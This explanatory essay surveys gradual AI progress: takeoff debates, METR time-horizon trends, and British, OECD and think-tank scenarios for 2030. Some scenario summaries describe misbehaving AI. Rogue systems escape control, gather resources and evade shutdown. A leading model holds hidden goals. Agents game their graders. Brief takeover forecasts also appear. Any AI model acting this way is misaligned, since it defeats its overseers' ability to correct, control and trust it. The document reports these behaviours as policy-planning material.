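# Gradual AI progress without a crisis: scenarios, jobs, diverging rules and governance

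## What does it mean for AI to progress gradually and without a crisis?

Gradual progress without a crisis is one of several futures that researchers and governments consider when they plan for AI. In it, AI systems keep improving step by step, people and organisations adopt them over several years, and no single disaster or breakthrough forces governments to act. In one rival account, AI takes over AI research before the end of the decade, and change comes too fast for any parliament to keep up.

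People use "gradual AI progress" to mean three different things. Some mean that AI's capability, or what a system can do when tested, rises slowly. Others mean that capability rises smoothly, without jumps. Still others mean that no crisis happens along the way, where a crisis is an event so harmful or alarming that it puts AI at the top of the political agenda and forces a decision. Progress can have any one of these properties without the other two.

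The useful concept for policy is a gradual trajectory, in which AI improves in steps small enough and far enough apart for institutions to respond between them. This is a much stricter condition than continuous progress, which only rules out sudden jumps.

### Smooth but fast, slow but dangerous

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI overtakes people at every cognitive task within about three years. This happens through recursive self-improvement, meaning AI does the research that produces its more capable successors. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explains that better systems speed up research and faster research produces better systems, with only about a year between the automation of coding and superintelligence. This loop doesn't require a sudden jump in capability at any step.

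In 2025, the *AI 2027* team and two of its best-known critics, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It describes the *AI 2027* view of progress as "continuous, but rapid". Narayanan and Kapoor expect effects more like those of electricity or the internet, spread out over years. But both sides agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until it can do virtually everything top humans can, and that until then industries will hand over tasks fairly slowly. So a few calm years would fit both views and be only weak evidence for either.

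Gradual progress can still be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. In the model it discusses, by the researcher Tom Davidson, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do a fifth of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

Slow progress does not by itself prevent disaster. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of scenarios for British policymakers to test their plans against, includes two that share the lowest score for AI capability. In "Slow Burn", defences against misuse generally keep pace with attacks. In "Open Frontier", freely downloadable models come close to the best closed ones, criminal groups launch frequent cyberattacks, and rogue AI systems cause service outages. The two differ in who has the AI and how well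 everyone else can defend themselves.

### The argument over takeoff

Researchers learned to separate speed from smoothness in a long argument about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated takeoff on a blog in 2008. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with each invention making the next possible over decades or centuries. Yudkowsky thought an AI that could improve itself might abruptly surpass everyone else. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a slow takeoff as one lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one as lasting months or years, and a fast one as lasting minutes to days.

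In 2018 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition of slow takeoff that people could check against economic statistics. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles.

Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be extremely fast by ordinary standards. The world economy grows at roughly 3% a year, and at that rate it doubles in about 23 years. In his scenario it would double in four years, which means growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling is expected to follow. On Bostrom's scale, this takeoff would count as moderate.

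AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* applies the same test to the past, looking for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It finds two apparent cases, one of them around the beginning of agriculture. Both were before 3000 BC, so by this measure even the Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff.

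Christiano's *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018) gives two reasons to expect AI to follow the pattern: a worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, and a somewhat worse AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any cognitive work a person can) would have almost as big an impact. If both hold, weaker systems will already have transformed the world by the time the strongest arrive. Christiano named nuclear weapons as the biggest historical exception, and thought the best counterargument was that humans have achieved far more than chimpanzees despite having similar brains. Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers are trying to make AI useful at every stage. According to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

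In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky accepted that progress is mostly continuous but denied that this helps. He gave the example of the first nuclear pile, which produced very little power an hour before it went critical, even though it was already almost critical. He argued that a precursor with 95% of the technology may have far less than 10% of the effect. He expected world output to stay on its usual trend until the world abruptly ended, in which case economic statistics would give no warning.

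The main question is whether AI's usefulness rises in step with the underlying technology or stays low until the technology crosses a threshold. Crossing a threshold doesn't always cause a crisis. Yudkowsky's own example of a broken trend, the Go-playing program AlphaGo, required no government response.

Economic output is an awkward measure of takeoff speed even if Christiano is right about the technology. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* makes this point by splitting the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. In an invented example, the AI part starts at a thousandth of the economy and quadruples every year, while the rest grows at 3% a year. Total output rises by only 70% in about the first four and a half years, then doubles in the next year. The AI part grows at a constant rate throughout, yet this is a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, because the one-year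 doubling begins before any four-year doubling is complete.

People have objected to the term "slow takeoff" for years. *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* argues that a smooth takeoff may well arrive sooner than a sharp one, since AI that is useful early can help make more AI. It warns that policymakers who hear "slow" will think they have more time than they do. Christiano's current view supports this warning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that Christiano now predicts very rapid progress very soon, sees a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months, and wants a pause. This is less of a change than it sounds, since the 2018 definition always allowed for a very short timeline.

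### How far a smooth curve can go

Smooth progress can be fast or slow, as a common measure of AI capability called the time horizon shows. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, calculates it. METR has over a hundred software tasks and times paid experts doing most of them. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks, fits a curve for the agent's chance of success against the human time, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%.

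A 12-hour horizon therefore means the AI has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take an expert 12 hours. The AI itself usually finishes several times faster than the expert. The horizon doesn't mean that the AI could do any 12 hours of somebody's job, because the tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, unlike most paid work.

The Government Office for Science, citing METR, gives a horizon of about 12 hours for February 2026. Suppose it doubles at fixed intervals over the 58 months from then until December 2030.

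| The horizon doubles every | Horizon in December 2030 | In full-time human work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | about 210 hours | about five weeks |
| 7 months | about 3,700 hours | nearly two years |
| 4 months | about 280,000 hours | about 140 years |

All the rows are equally smooth, but the last figure is more than a thousand times the first. These figures are arithmetic, not a forecast. METR already calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it is hard to say what a 280,000-hour task would be. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows how long the horizon would have to be for a company to do without its human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

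The rates in the two quicker rows are plausible, though. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time at about 196 days over the whole record and about 131 days since 2023. The 14-month row requires progress to slow to about half its long-run pace.

Professional forecasters can still misjudge the pace of AI progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* discusses a guess that AI would reach a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. By February, a new model had already reached about 12 hours.

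### Scenarios, forecasts and actual use

A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future that people use to test plans. A forecast says how likely something is, or when it will happen, and can turn out wrong. The Government Office for Science offers only scenarios, which it says "are not predictions", and does not assess how likely they are. *AI 2027* mixes the two. It aimed at "predictive accuracy", but Lifland told Filan that only the main points were best guesses and that many details were individually unlikely. For instance, the particular goals that the story gives its AIs had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

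Lifland also described a mistake scenario writers can make, especially in stories without a crisis. If, for illustration, something very strange has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely next step will never include it. But over the 58 months to December 2030, a steady 3% a month adds up to about an 83% chance of at least one such event. A future in which every month looks normal can therefore be the most natural one to write and still be unlikely to happen.

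People also have to use a new AI capability before it has much effect. Adoption is the decision of a person or organisation to use a technology, and diffusion is the wider social process by which adoption spreads and deepens, including changes to organisations, habits and laws. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that a long causal chain links capability to social impact, and that benefits and risks appear when people deploy AI, not when developers build it. Daily life could therefore change slowly even if capability advances quickly.

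Even if AI spread slowly, its effects would be hard to foresee. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2021 essay about the years to 2026 by Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*. They say its technical predictions proved "eerily accurate", but its predictions about society mostly got even the direction of change wrong.

### How much time a government has

For a government, whether AI progress is gradual depends on how much time it has to observe what AI is doing, pass a law, and correct the law when it turns out to be wrong. Suppose a statute takes three years from first draft to taking effect. In that time the horizon grows about sixfold if it doubles every 14 months, 35-fold if it doubles every 7 months, and 512-fold if it doubles every 4. At the slowest rate, officials might be able to see how the law works and amend it while it still roughly fits the systems its drafters had in mind. At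 the fastest, a rule that depends on what AI can do would be out of date long before it took effect. An agency that can change its rules in a month might still be able to keep up with progress that is far too fast for a legislature.

Past observations of AI are more useful for predicting what comes next when progress is smooth. If progress comes in jumps, last year's evidence is a poor guide to next year, and a quiet period may be misleading. In its outlook for the Slow Burn scenario, the Government Office for Science warns that slower progress could make institutions more likely to be "surprised" by sudden breakthroughs later.

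Whether there is a crisis affects when a government starts to use the time it has. One commenter on *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* proposed dropping "slow" and "fast" and instead measuring the time between when senior officials realize what is coming and when AI systems could take over if they tried. The commenter acknowledged that many people doubt AI systems will ever be able to take over. But when officials realize what is coming depends on them as well as on the technology, and if nothing alarming happens, they could lose years of a slow takeoff before they act.

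## What do published scenarios say a gradual world would look like?

Britain's Government Office for Science, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and a European think tank have each published scenarios for AI around 2030 that include slow or steady futures. In all three sets, people keep finding new uses for AI even where AI itself stops improving.

### How British officials built five futures

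The British scenarios began in 2023, when officials had to produce something quickly for that year's AI Safety Summit. They consulted over 70 experts and chose five "critical uncertainties", factors that matter greatly to the future of AI but that nobody can predict well. For each one they described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gave 32 combinations. They then checked every outcome against every other and removed the inconsistent combinations, leaving 13. The experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

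In June 2026 the Government Office for Science rewrote all five scenarios. It kept the framework but now treats job losses separately from adoption, so there are six uncertainties. Each scenario is scored from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty. One of the six, "distribution", covers how many companies and countries have leading AI and how easily everyone else can get it.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
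|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are relative to what seemed plausible for 2030. Even a score of 1 means AI much better than that of early 2026 for capability, and use by a lot of people for adoption.

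### Two slow futures

The AI in Slow Burn is almost the same as the AI in Open Frontier. By 2030 it beats experts in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as software engineering, and it writes nearly all code. On well-defined jobs it is about as good as a competent human assistant. Skilled people are still better at strategy, negotiation and other open-ended work, and someone still has to step in occasionally. AI speeds up AI research but doesn't take it over. In both scenarios, progress slows after 2028.

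In Slow Burn, AI progress slows because developers run short of computing power and of good data for specialised work, and because current model designs reach their limits. AI shares fall sharply in 2028. Many start-ups collapse and British growth weakens for a while, though there is no recession. The surviving companies put more effort into turning their existing models into products.

Many organisations use AI in this future, but most use it only lightly. Well-funded digital firms use it heavily, while unreliable systems, legal liability and public hostility limit its use elsewhere. The Government Office for Science compares the pace to the spread of electricity in the early twentieth century. Job losses mostly affect junior staff in areas such as software, customer service and accountancy, and often come through reduced hiring. Many people who lose their jobs still take large pay cuts,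 hostile states use AI agents to sway voters online, and many young people come to depend on AI companions.

In the Open Frontier scenario, conflict in East Asia disrupts the supply of chips, and computing power becomes scarce. The best closed models need a lot of it, so businesses switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Chinese systems become the default outside the US and Europe. Because AI is cheap and easy to adapt, it spreads about as fast as the internet did in the early 2000s. Firms in the sectors most exposed to AI lay off junior staff and some middle managers.

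The same openness helps explain the cyberattacks and rogue systems in this future. Users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, and no company can monitor what they do with it. Automated hacking campaigns last for weeks, and systems that escape their operators' control gather resources and evade shutdown. Western regulators can't do much about these threats because their rules have little effect on the leading Chinese models.

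The main lesson of the British scenarios is that the pace of AI progress alone does not determine what happens to society. A ministry that tracked only how good the best AI was could not tell these two futures apart. It would also have to track how far open models lag behind closed ones, how much freedom companies give their AI systems, and whether defenders are keeping up with attackers.

This lesson is partly a product of the method, because the experts voted for variety. The scores show only that informed people found both futures coherent, which doesn't mean that both could easily happen. But the mechanism behind the contrast is believable on its own, because removing the safeguards from an open model is no harder when the best models are improving slowly.

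### Steady outcomes from faster AI

In Augmented Growth, AI progress doesn't slow down. By 2030, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and can do most of what a remote worker does, including projects that would take an experienced human a month or more. Society still adjusts fairly smoothly, with stable unemployment and real wages growing as fast as they did in the 2000s. About half of businesses have adopted AI, which has spread roughly as fast as smartphones did in the 2010s.

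People keep their jobs in this future partly because of law and social expectations, and partly because computing power is scarce and companies have to choose where to use AI. Most companies use it to produce more with the staff they have. However, many workers lose skills they no longer practise and struggle when the AI fails, and some lower-skilled jobs become harder and less rewarding.

Transformation Economy has the same capability score but much worse outcomes. An AI replacement costs far less than a human worker, so most firms automate many of their remote jobs from 2029 onwards. Only half the people they replace find new work. Unemployment rises to recession levels and consumers spend less, which cancels out nearly all the growth AI would otherwise have brought to Britain. Two American companies hold almost the whole market and take much of the profit.

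Take-Off is the only British scenario with recursive self-improvement. AI surpasses experts at virtually every cognitive task from 2029, and the leading system has hidden goals that it picked up in training. Growth is rapid, but unemployment is higher than in a recession, and the US and China neglect safety as they race each other.

Augmented Growth has the best scores for security and cooperation among the British scenarios, but it still includes dangerous incidents. These incidents push developers to make AI safer, and push the EU, the US and their allies to agree on safety standards. Slow Burn has no comparable shock and scores only 3 for cooperation.

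### The OECD's four paths

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, February 2026) sets out four scenarios. It is an OECD working paper, not the organisation's official view. The scenarios focus on what AI will be able to do and how much human help it will need, and each has a historical parallel.

- **Progress stalls.** AI in 2030 is much like AI in 2025. It quickly does tasks that take people hours, but people have to write detailed prompts, supply the background and check the results. The parallel is passenger aircraft, which got faster from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots.
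- **Progress slows.** AI handles well-defined tasks that take people hours or days. People still define the task, give guidance and review important decisions. The discovery of antibiotics slowed in this way after the 1960s, once researchers had found the easy ones.
- **Progress continues.** AI advances as much between 2025 and 2030 as it did between 2020 and 2025. It can do many month-long professional tasks on a computer, and people mainly set its goals and limits. The parallel is Moore's law, the steady doubling of computer chips' power over five decades.
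- **Progress accelerates.** AI equals or surpasses people at most or all cognitive tasks, and can pursue a broad strategy and revise it when circumstances change. The parallel is DNA sequencing, where new methods made costs fall faster and faster.

Each path has serious arguments behind it. Developers could probably keep scaling up until 2030, when the largest training run might use 10,000 times the computing power that went into GPT-4. It might also draw about 6 gigawatts of electricity, close to a third of what all American data centres use today. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power developers needed for a given level of performance also halved about every eight months. But progress could slow if training models to reason doesn't help much outside fields like mathematics and coding, or if investors stop paying for ever larger models. Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine experts,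 who mostly expected something between "slows" and "continues", though all of them thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible.

The OECD team illustrated the four paths by projecting METR's time horizons to mid-2030. For software engineering, the horizon would stop at four hours, twice its 2025 level, if progress stalls. If progress slows, each doubling would take 30% longer than the one before, and the horizon would reach two days. If progress continues at the current rate, doubling about every seven months, the horizon would reach 24 days. If progress accelerates, each doubling would come 10% faster than the one before, and the horizon would exceed a month.

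The "two days" and "24 days" must be 24-hour days. A four-hour ceiling implies a starting point of about two hours. If that doubles every seven months from October 2025 to mid-2030, it reaches roughly 565 hours, or about 24 days of 24 hours each. In 40-hour working weeks, the "24 days" is more than 14 weeks and the "two days" is a little over one week. Reading them as eight-hour workdays would understate both by a factor of three.

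The projections for other kinds of work are less reliable. The projected 2030 horizon for using a computer through its screen is three minutes if progress stalls, three hours if it slows and more than a month if it continues. In the last case, computer use overtakes software engineering despite starting with a horizon about 80 times shorter. Its horizon would have to double about every four months for nearly five years to do so.

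*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives a reason to doubt such long projections from short tasks. It reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks and found that tasks taking a human 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. If computer use follows the same pattern, quick early gains are weak evidence about progress in later years.

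Each OECD path also has variants in which some skills lag behind others. Several of these could keep change gradual even if AI did very well on tests:

- In "AI as a Narrow Tool", models get better at coding and mathematics but can't string tasks together to reach a larger goal.
- "Socially-Limited AI" copes with a written conversation but not with a group of people.
- "Forgetful AI" is creative and good at planning, but it fails when a task requires it to remember what it has learned on the job.
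- "Digital-Only AI" is very capable on a computer and of little use for physical work.

With any of these, some occupations could change quickly while others hardly changed, and a single measure of progress would miss the difference.

### A plateau with two endings

*The future of AI*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, has five scenarios. They vary in whether AI research becomes automated and progress speeds up, and in whether one actor dominates or many compete. Each scenario has two endings. The most gradual scenario is "Plateau".

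In Plateau, developers run out of good text from the internet, and artificial data is too expensive and too poor to replace it. They train AI agents with software that grades their work, but the agents learn to get high grades without learning the task. A trade war and disappointing returns scare off investors. Developers turn to small, cheap models that run on phones and laptops, and businesses take years to fit AI into their more complicated processes. In 2027 a fictional company, FrontierAI, makes a last attempt at a breakthrough with a training run five times larger than any previous public one.

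In the first ending, "A bright winter", the attempt fails. AI shares crash and many start-ups fold, but the tools that already exist stay cheap and popular. Most people have time to adapt. Doctors, for example, learn to check an AI's recommendations against their own judgement. By 2029 most people see AI as just another tool.

In the second, "Decentralised mayhem", the attempt succeeds. Four months later a rival releases an open-weight model that is nearly as good, and by December 2027 outsiders have broken its protections. A wave of ransomware hits shops, logistics networks and local governments. The US, the EU and China hurriedly ban the open release of large models, but nobody can recall the copies already in circulation.

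The two endings share the same history up to the middle of 2027. By then, a government would have seen about a year of flattening progress and few major incidents, and could not have told which ending was coming. The bad ending also depends on a jump in capability, so it stops being a gradual future halfway through.

The table compares the slower and steadier scenarios from all three sets. A dash means that the scenario doesn't deal with the matter.

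| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Adoption | Jobs | Cooperation | What slows progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science: Slow Burn | Beats experts where answers are easy to check, weaker at open-ended work | Wide but shallow | Fewer junior jobs in some sectors | Rivalry without serious escalation | Too little computing power and data, limits of model design |
| Government Office for Science: Open Frontier | Same as Slow Burn | Deep in digital sectors | Layoffs in the most exposed sectors | Rival American and Chinese blocs | Conflict that disrupts chip supply |
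| Government Office for Science: Augmented Growth | Matches an average person at most cognitive tasks | About half of businesses | Stable unemployment, many changed roles | Allies share safety standards | Little so far, though computing power and data are getting scarce |
| Hobbs and colleagues: Progress Stalls | Much the same as in 2025 | Keeps spreading | – | – | Hard technical limits or a collapse in investment |
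| Hobbs and colleagues: Progress Slows | Does well-defined tasks of hours to days | – | – | – | Weaker returns from larger models, shortages of money, power and data |
| Hobbs and colleagues: Progress Continues | Does month-long tasks on a computer | – | – | – | Nothing decisive before 2030 |
| Centre for Future Generations: Plateau | Useful in narrow applications by 2029 | Steady, but slow in complex businesses | Creators work with AI in the calmer ending | Trade war, some agreement on biosecurity | Lack of data, agents that fool their graders, loss of investment |

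### What AI had already reached by late 2026

The OECD's evidence ends in October 2025, and its ratings of existing AI describe systems from late 2024. Its scenario for a stall in AI progress capped software tasks at four hours, a figure that was already out of date when it was published in February 2026. By that month, METR's measurements had reached about 12 hours.

In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the main result, which is that the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or about 40 hours, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The OECD's figure for slowing progress was 48 hours in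 mid-2030, so AI had nearly reached that level three and a half years early.

On the OECD's assumptions, the software horizon should have been about seven hours by November 2026 if progress continued, and about eight if it accelerated. The measured figure was about 40 hours, around five times higher than either. METR has added longer tasks to its tests, which may explain part of the gap. But starting from 40 hours, the horizon would reach the "continues" figure of 24 round-the-clock days (576 hours) by mid-2030 even if progress slowed and it doubled only once every 11 months.

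The 40-hour figure is rough. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take over each task. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true figure could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. That whole range is at least four times the figure for the OECD's stall scenario and far below the 576 hours for "continues".

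AI is also especially good at software. A January note by METR (2026) estimated that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, and that one AI model had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. AI has since improved at computer use. According to OpenAI, its GPT-6 Astra model scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and works for roughly 40 minutes on each task. That isn't a time horizon, which is based on how long tasks take humans, but it is hard to reconcile with a stall at three-minute tasks.

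The British description of slow progress has also become dated. In both Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI in 2030 completes software tasks that would take an experienced human days, which AI could already do by November 2026. Progress could still slow after 2028, as these scenarios suppose. But even if the length of the tasks AI can complete doubled only every seven months until then, it would be about 12 working weeks when the slowdown began. Unless the slowdown comes much sooner, AI in a world like Slow Burn will be much more capable than the scenario describes.

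AI models still had the weaknesses given in the British description, though. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In Slow Burn, skilled humans keep their lead on open-ended tasks like these.

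AI had not reached the higher British level, at which it can do most of a remote worker's tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. That standard is more demanding than the one in the British scenarios, because Epoch hires specialists and the scenarios require AI to match only an average person. But the results do show that there is still a gap between scoring well on benchmarks and doing a job well.

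One feature of the Open Frontier scenario was partly in place by 2026. The Government Office for Science cites an estimate that open-weight models match the best closed ones after about three months, a delay it considers negligible for adoption. In the Transformation Economy scenario, the lag is around 18 months.

Plateau has been the least accurate scenario so far. In it, progress flattens further and investors desert AI by late 2026. But METR's trend was still exponential in November 2026, and Anthropic, a leading AI company, had just had a very successful stock market launch, according to Newsroom America. A plateau could still come later. Hobbs and colleagues suggest one version, in which AI advances rapidly until 2027 and then stops.

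### What the scenarios leave out

None of the three sets of scenarios gives probabilities, so readers may assume their own. Two of the five British scenarios have slow progress, but that doesn't make slow progress 40% likely. The experts chose the scenarios in 2023 for contrast, and would have wanted a slow one even if they had thought it improbable.

The British scenarios also leave out anything the UK government might do in response, so that officials can add a policy to each one and see whether it helps. This is reasonable for testing policies, but it makes every future look worse than it probably would be. In the original set, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), officials also deliberately left out any mostly benign future, though they said it was implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. In 2026 they added the Augmented Growth scenario,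 partly to correct the balance. That scenario doesn't entirely leave out UK action, because the allies who agree on safety standards include the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance to which Britain belongs.

Leaving out policy distorts slow futures most, because they give governments the most time to act. In Slow Burn, the British government has years to help the junior workers who lose out, but the scenario deliberately assumes it never does. A fair comparison between slow and fast futures would have to include what governments could do with the extra time.

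Officials may also drop the slow scenarios. When Britain's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios for its own planning, it assumed that AI would be highly capable and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. That assumption was reasonable on the evidence of late 2026, but it also removed the two scenarios with the lowest adoption, and a health service could easily be slow to adopt very capable AI.

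No British scenario combines very capable AI with low adoption, though this is the combination that most resembles the present. The Government Office for Science generally assumed that better AI leads to more use, but conceded that law, culture and organisational habits might prevent this. In 2026, only about a quarter of British firms used AI, and within those firms fewer than a third of employees did. By the end of that year, AI could do a week's work on some software tasks.

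## Why might society change more slowly than AI does?

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, gives the best-known explanation for the gap between what AI can do and how much people use it. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, published it in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity, and they expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

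### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

In their model, researchers first develop a method, such as the large language model. Companies then build applications with it. In early adoption, people and firms start using the applications and learn what they are good for. The last stage is structural adaptation, in which organisations, professions and laws change to take full advantage of the technology.

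Narayanan used software as the example in a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* The keynote appeared in the pair's newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. Coding agents are the application that made language models useful to programmers. At first, many programmers let the agents write whole programs with little supervision. They learned that this was a bad way to make software people depend on, and developed more careful methods. Adaptation might mean companies write software for each team instead of buying a product made for everyone. Narayanan called this speculation and said adaptation had not really started, even in software.

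Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends least on the limits to how fast AI methods improve. They mention the cost of computing power and AI researchers' tendency to crowd around popular ideas. That tendency led the field to neglect neural networks for decades. But they say their case would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, for instance through recursive self-improvement.

Applications take longer to develop because developers often need real-world experience. The game-playing program AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, by driving and collecting data, but their developers needed more than two decades because a crash does much more harm than a lost game and each round of testing could be only slightly more ambitious than the last. Much of an organisation's knowledge is also tacit and held in its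 employees' heads, so developers may have to learn how the work is done one sector, or even one company, at a time. New medicines are held up by trials, which can take 10 to 15 years and involve thousands of people. A better model might propose a better drug, but patients would still need time to respond to it.

People who make high-stakes decisions have good reason to adopt AI slowly at first. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes a tool made by the health software company Epic to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis, so it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 uses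 of statistics to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on simple, decades-old methods.

Adaptation is the slowest stage because it requires people to act together. A worker can learn a new tool in a few weeks, but changing a licensing law or a profession's standards takes agreement among many people, some of whom will be worse off. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the problems caused by the delay are obvious.

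### What happened when factories got electricity

The main precedent for this slow change is the electrification of factories, as the economic historian Paul David described it. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, and belts and gears carried its power to the machines. When electricity arrived, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric power source but left the rest of the factory as it was, which brought little benefit.

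Electricity's real advantage was that wires could carry it anywhere, so machines no longer had to stand where drive belts could reach them. Owners could arrange them in the order of the work, as a production line. But that required new buildings and new ways of managing the work. Workers had more autonomy, so firms also had to hire and train them differently. No one could design all this in advance, so industries had to experiment to find out what worked. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, the spread of electric power did not show up in productivity statistics.

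Narayanan thinks companies hoping to swap an AI agent for an employee are repeating the factory owners' mistake. On this view, the large gains will come after firms redesign jobs around AI, perhaps a couple of decades from now.

The history of electrification is good evidence that a general-purpose technology can be widespread and still do little for productivity, but it is weaker evidence of how long that lasts. Factories are expensive and stand for decades, so their owners have reason to put off replacing them. An insurance office can reorganise its claims department without replacing its building. AI can also at least draft a plan for the reorganisation, whereas electricity couldn't help anyone design a better factory.

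The expected pace also depends on which earlier technology AI is compared with. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique of the essay, argues that AI is less like the personal computer than like smartphones, search engines and social media, which became widespread within years rather than decades. It also questions whether AI is comparable to electricity at all, because earlier technologies gave people better tools for carrying out their ideas, while AI imitates the thinking itself. These objections are a reason to distrust the figure of 40 years, but they don't provide a better one.

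### Why a tenfold speed-up can save so little time

Even where people use AI heavily, it may speed up only part of their work. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, divide a software engineer's job into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering it, which includes testing the product and taking responsibility for it. AI has mostly sped up the building, which Narayanan estimates was "maybe one-third" of the work to begin with.

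Suppose a project takes 30 days, ten for each of its three parts, and AI makes the building ten times faster. Building now takes one day and the other two parts still take 20, so the project takes 21 days, about 1.4 times as fast as before. Even if AI did the building instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so faster building alone can't make it more than 1.5 times as fast.

The picture changes a lot once AI reaches the other two thirds.

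| What AI makes ten times faster | Length of the project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Building only | 21 days | 1.4 |
| Building and one other part | 12 days | 2.5 |
| All three parts | 3 days | 10 |

The technical improvement is the same in each row, but the one in the last row has by far the largest effect. A profession could therefore see modest gains for years and then very large ones once the final bottleneck is removed. Bottlenecks slow change while they last, but the change that follows their removal may not be gradual.

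The one-third figure is also only a rough average. A 2019 paper that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that earlier studies put coding at 9% to 61% of developers' time. Making coding ten times faster would speed up the whole job by less than a tenth at the low end of that range, but would more than double its pace at the high end.

There is some direct evidence for the bottleneck. Narayanan and Kapoor report a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more software releases. If building were a third of the work and became eight times faster, releases would rise by about 41%, which is reasonably close to the 30% observed. But lines of code are a crude measure, since an agent may write more than the job needs, and releases vary in size.

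Narayanan and Kapoor don't think AI will take over the work of deciding and delivering. Once anyone can hand a decision to AI, they argue, it no longer gives a company an edge over its competitors, and people move on to harder decisions. They also think that someone has to understand the software well enough to answer for it, and that societies can require this by law even if AI becomes good enough to make it unnecessary.

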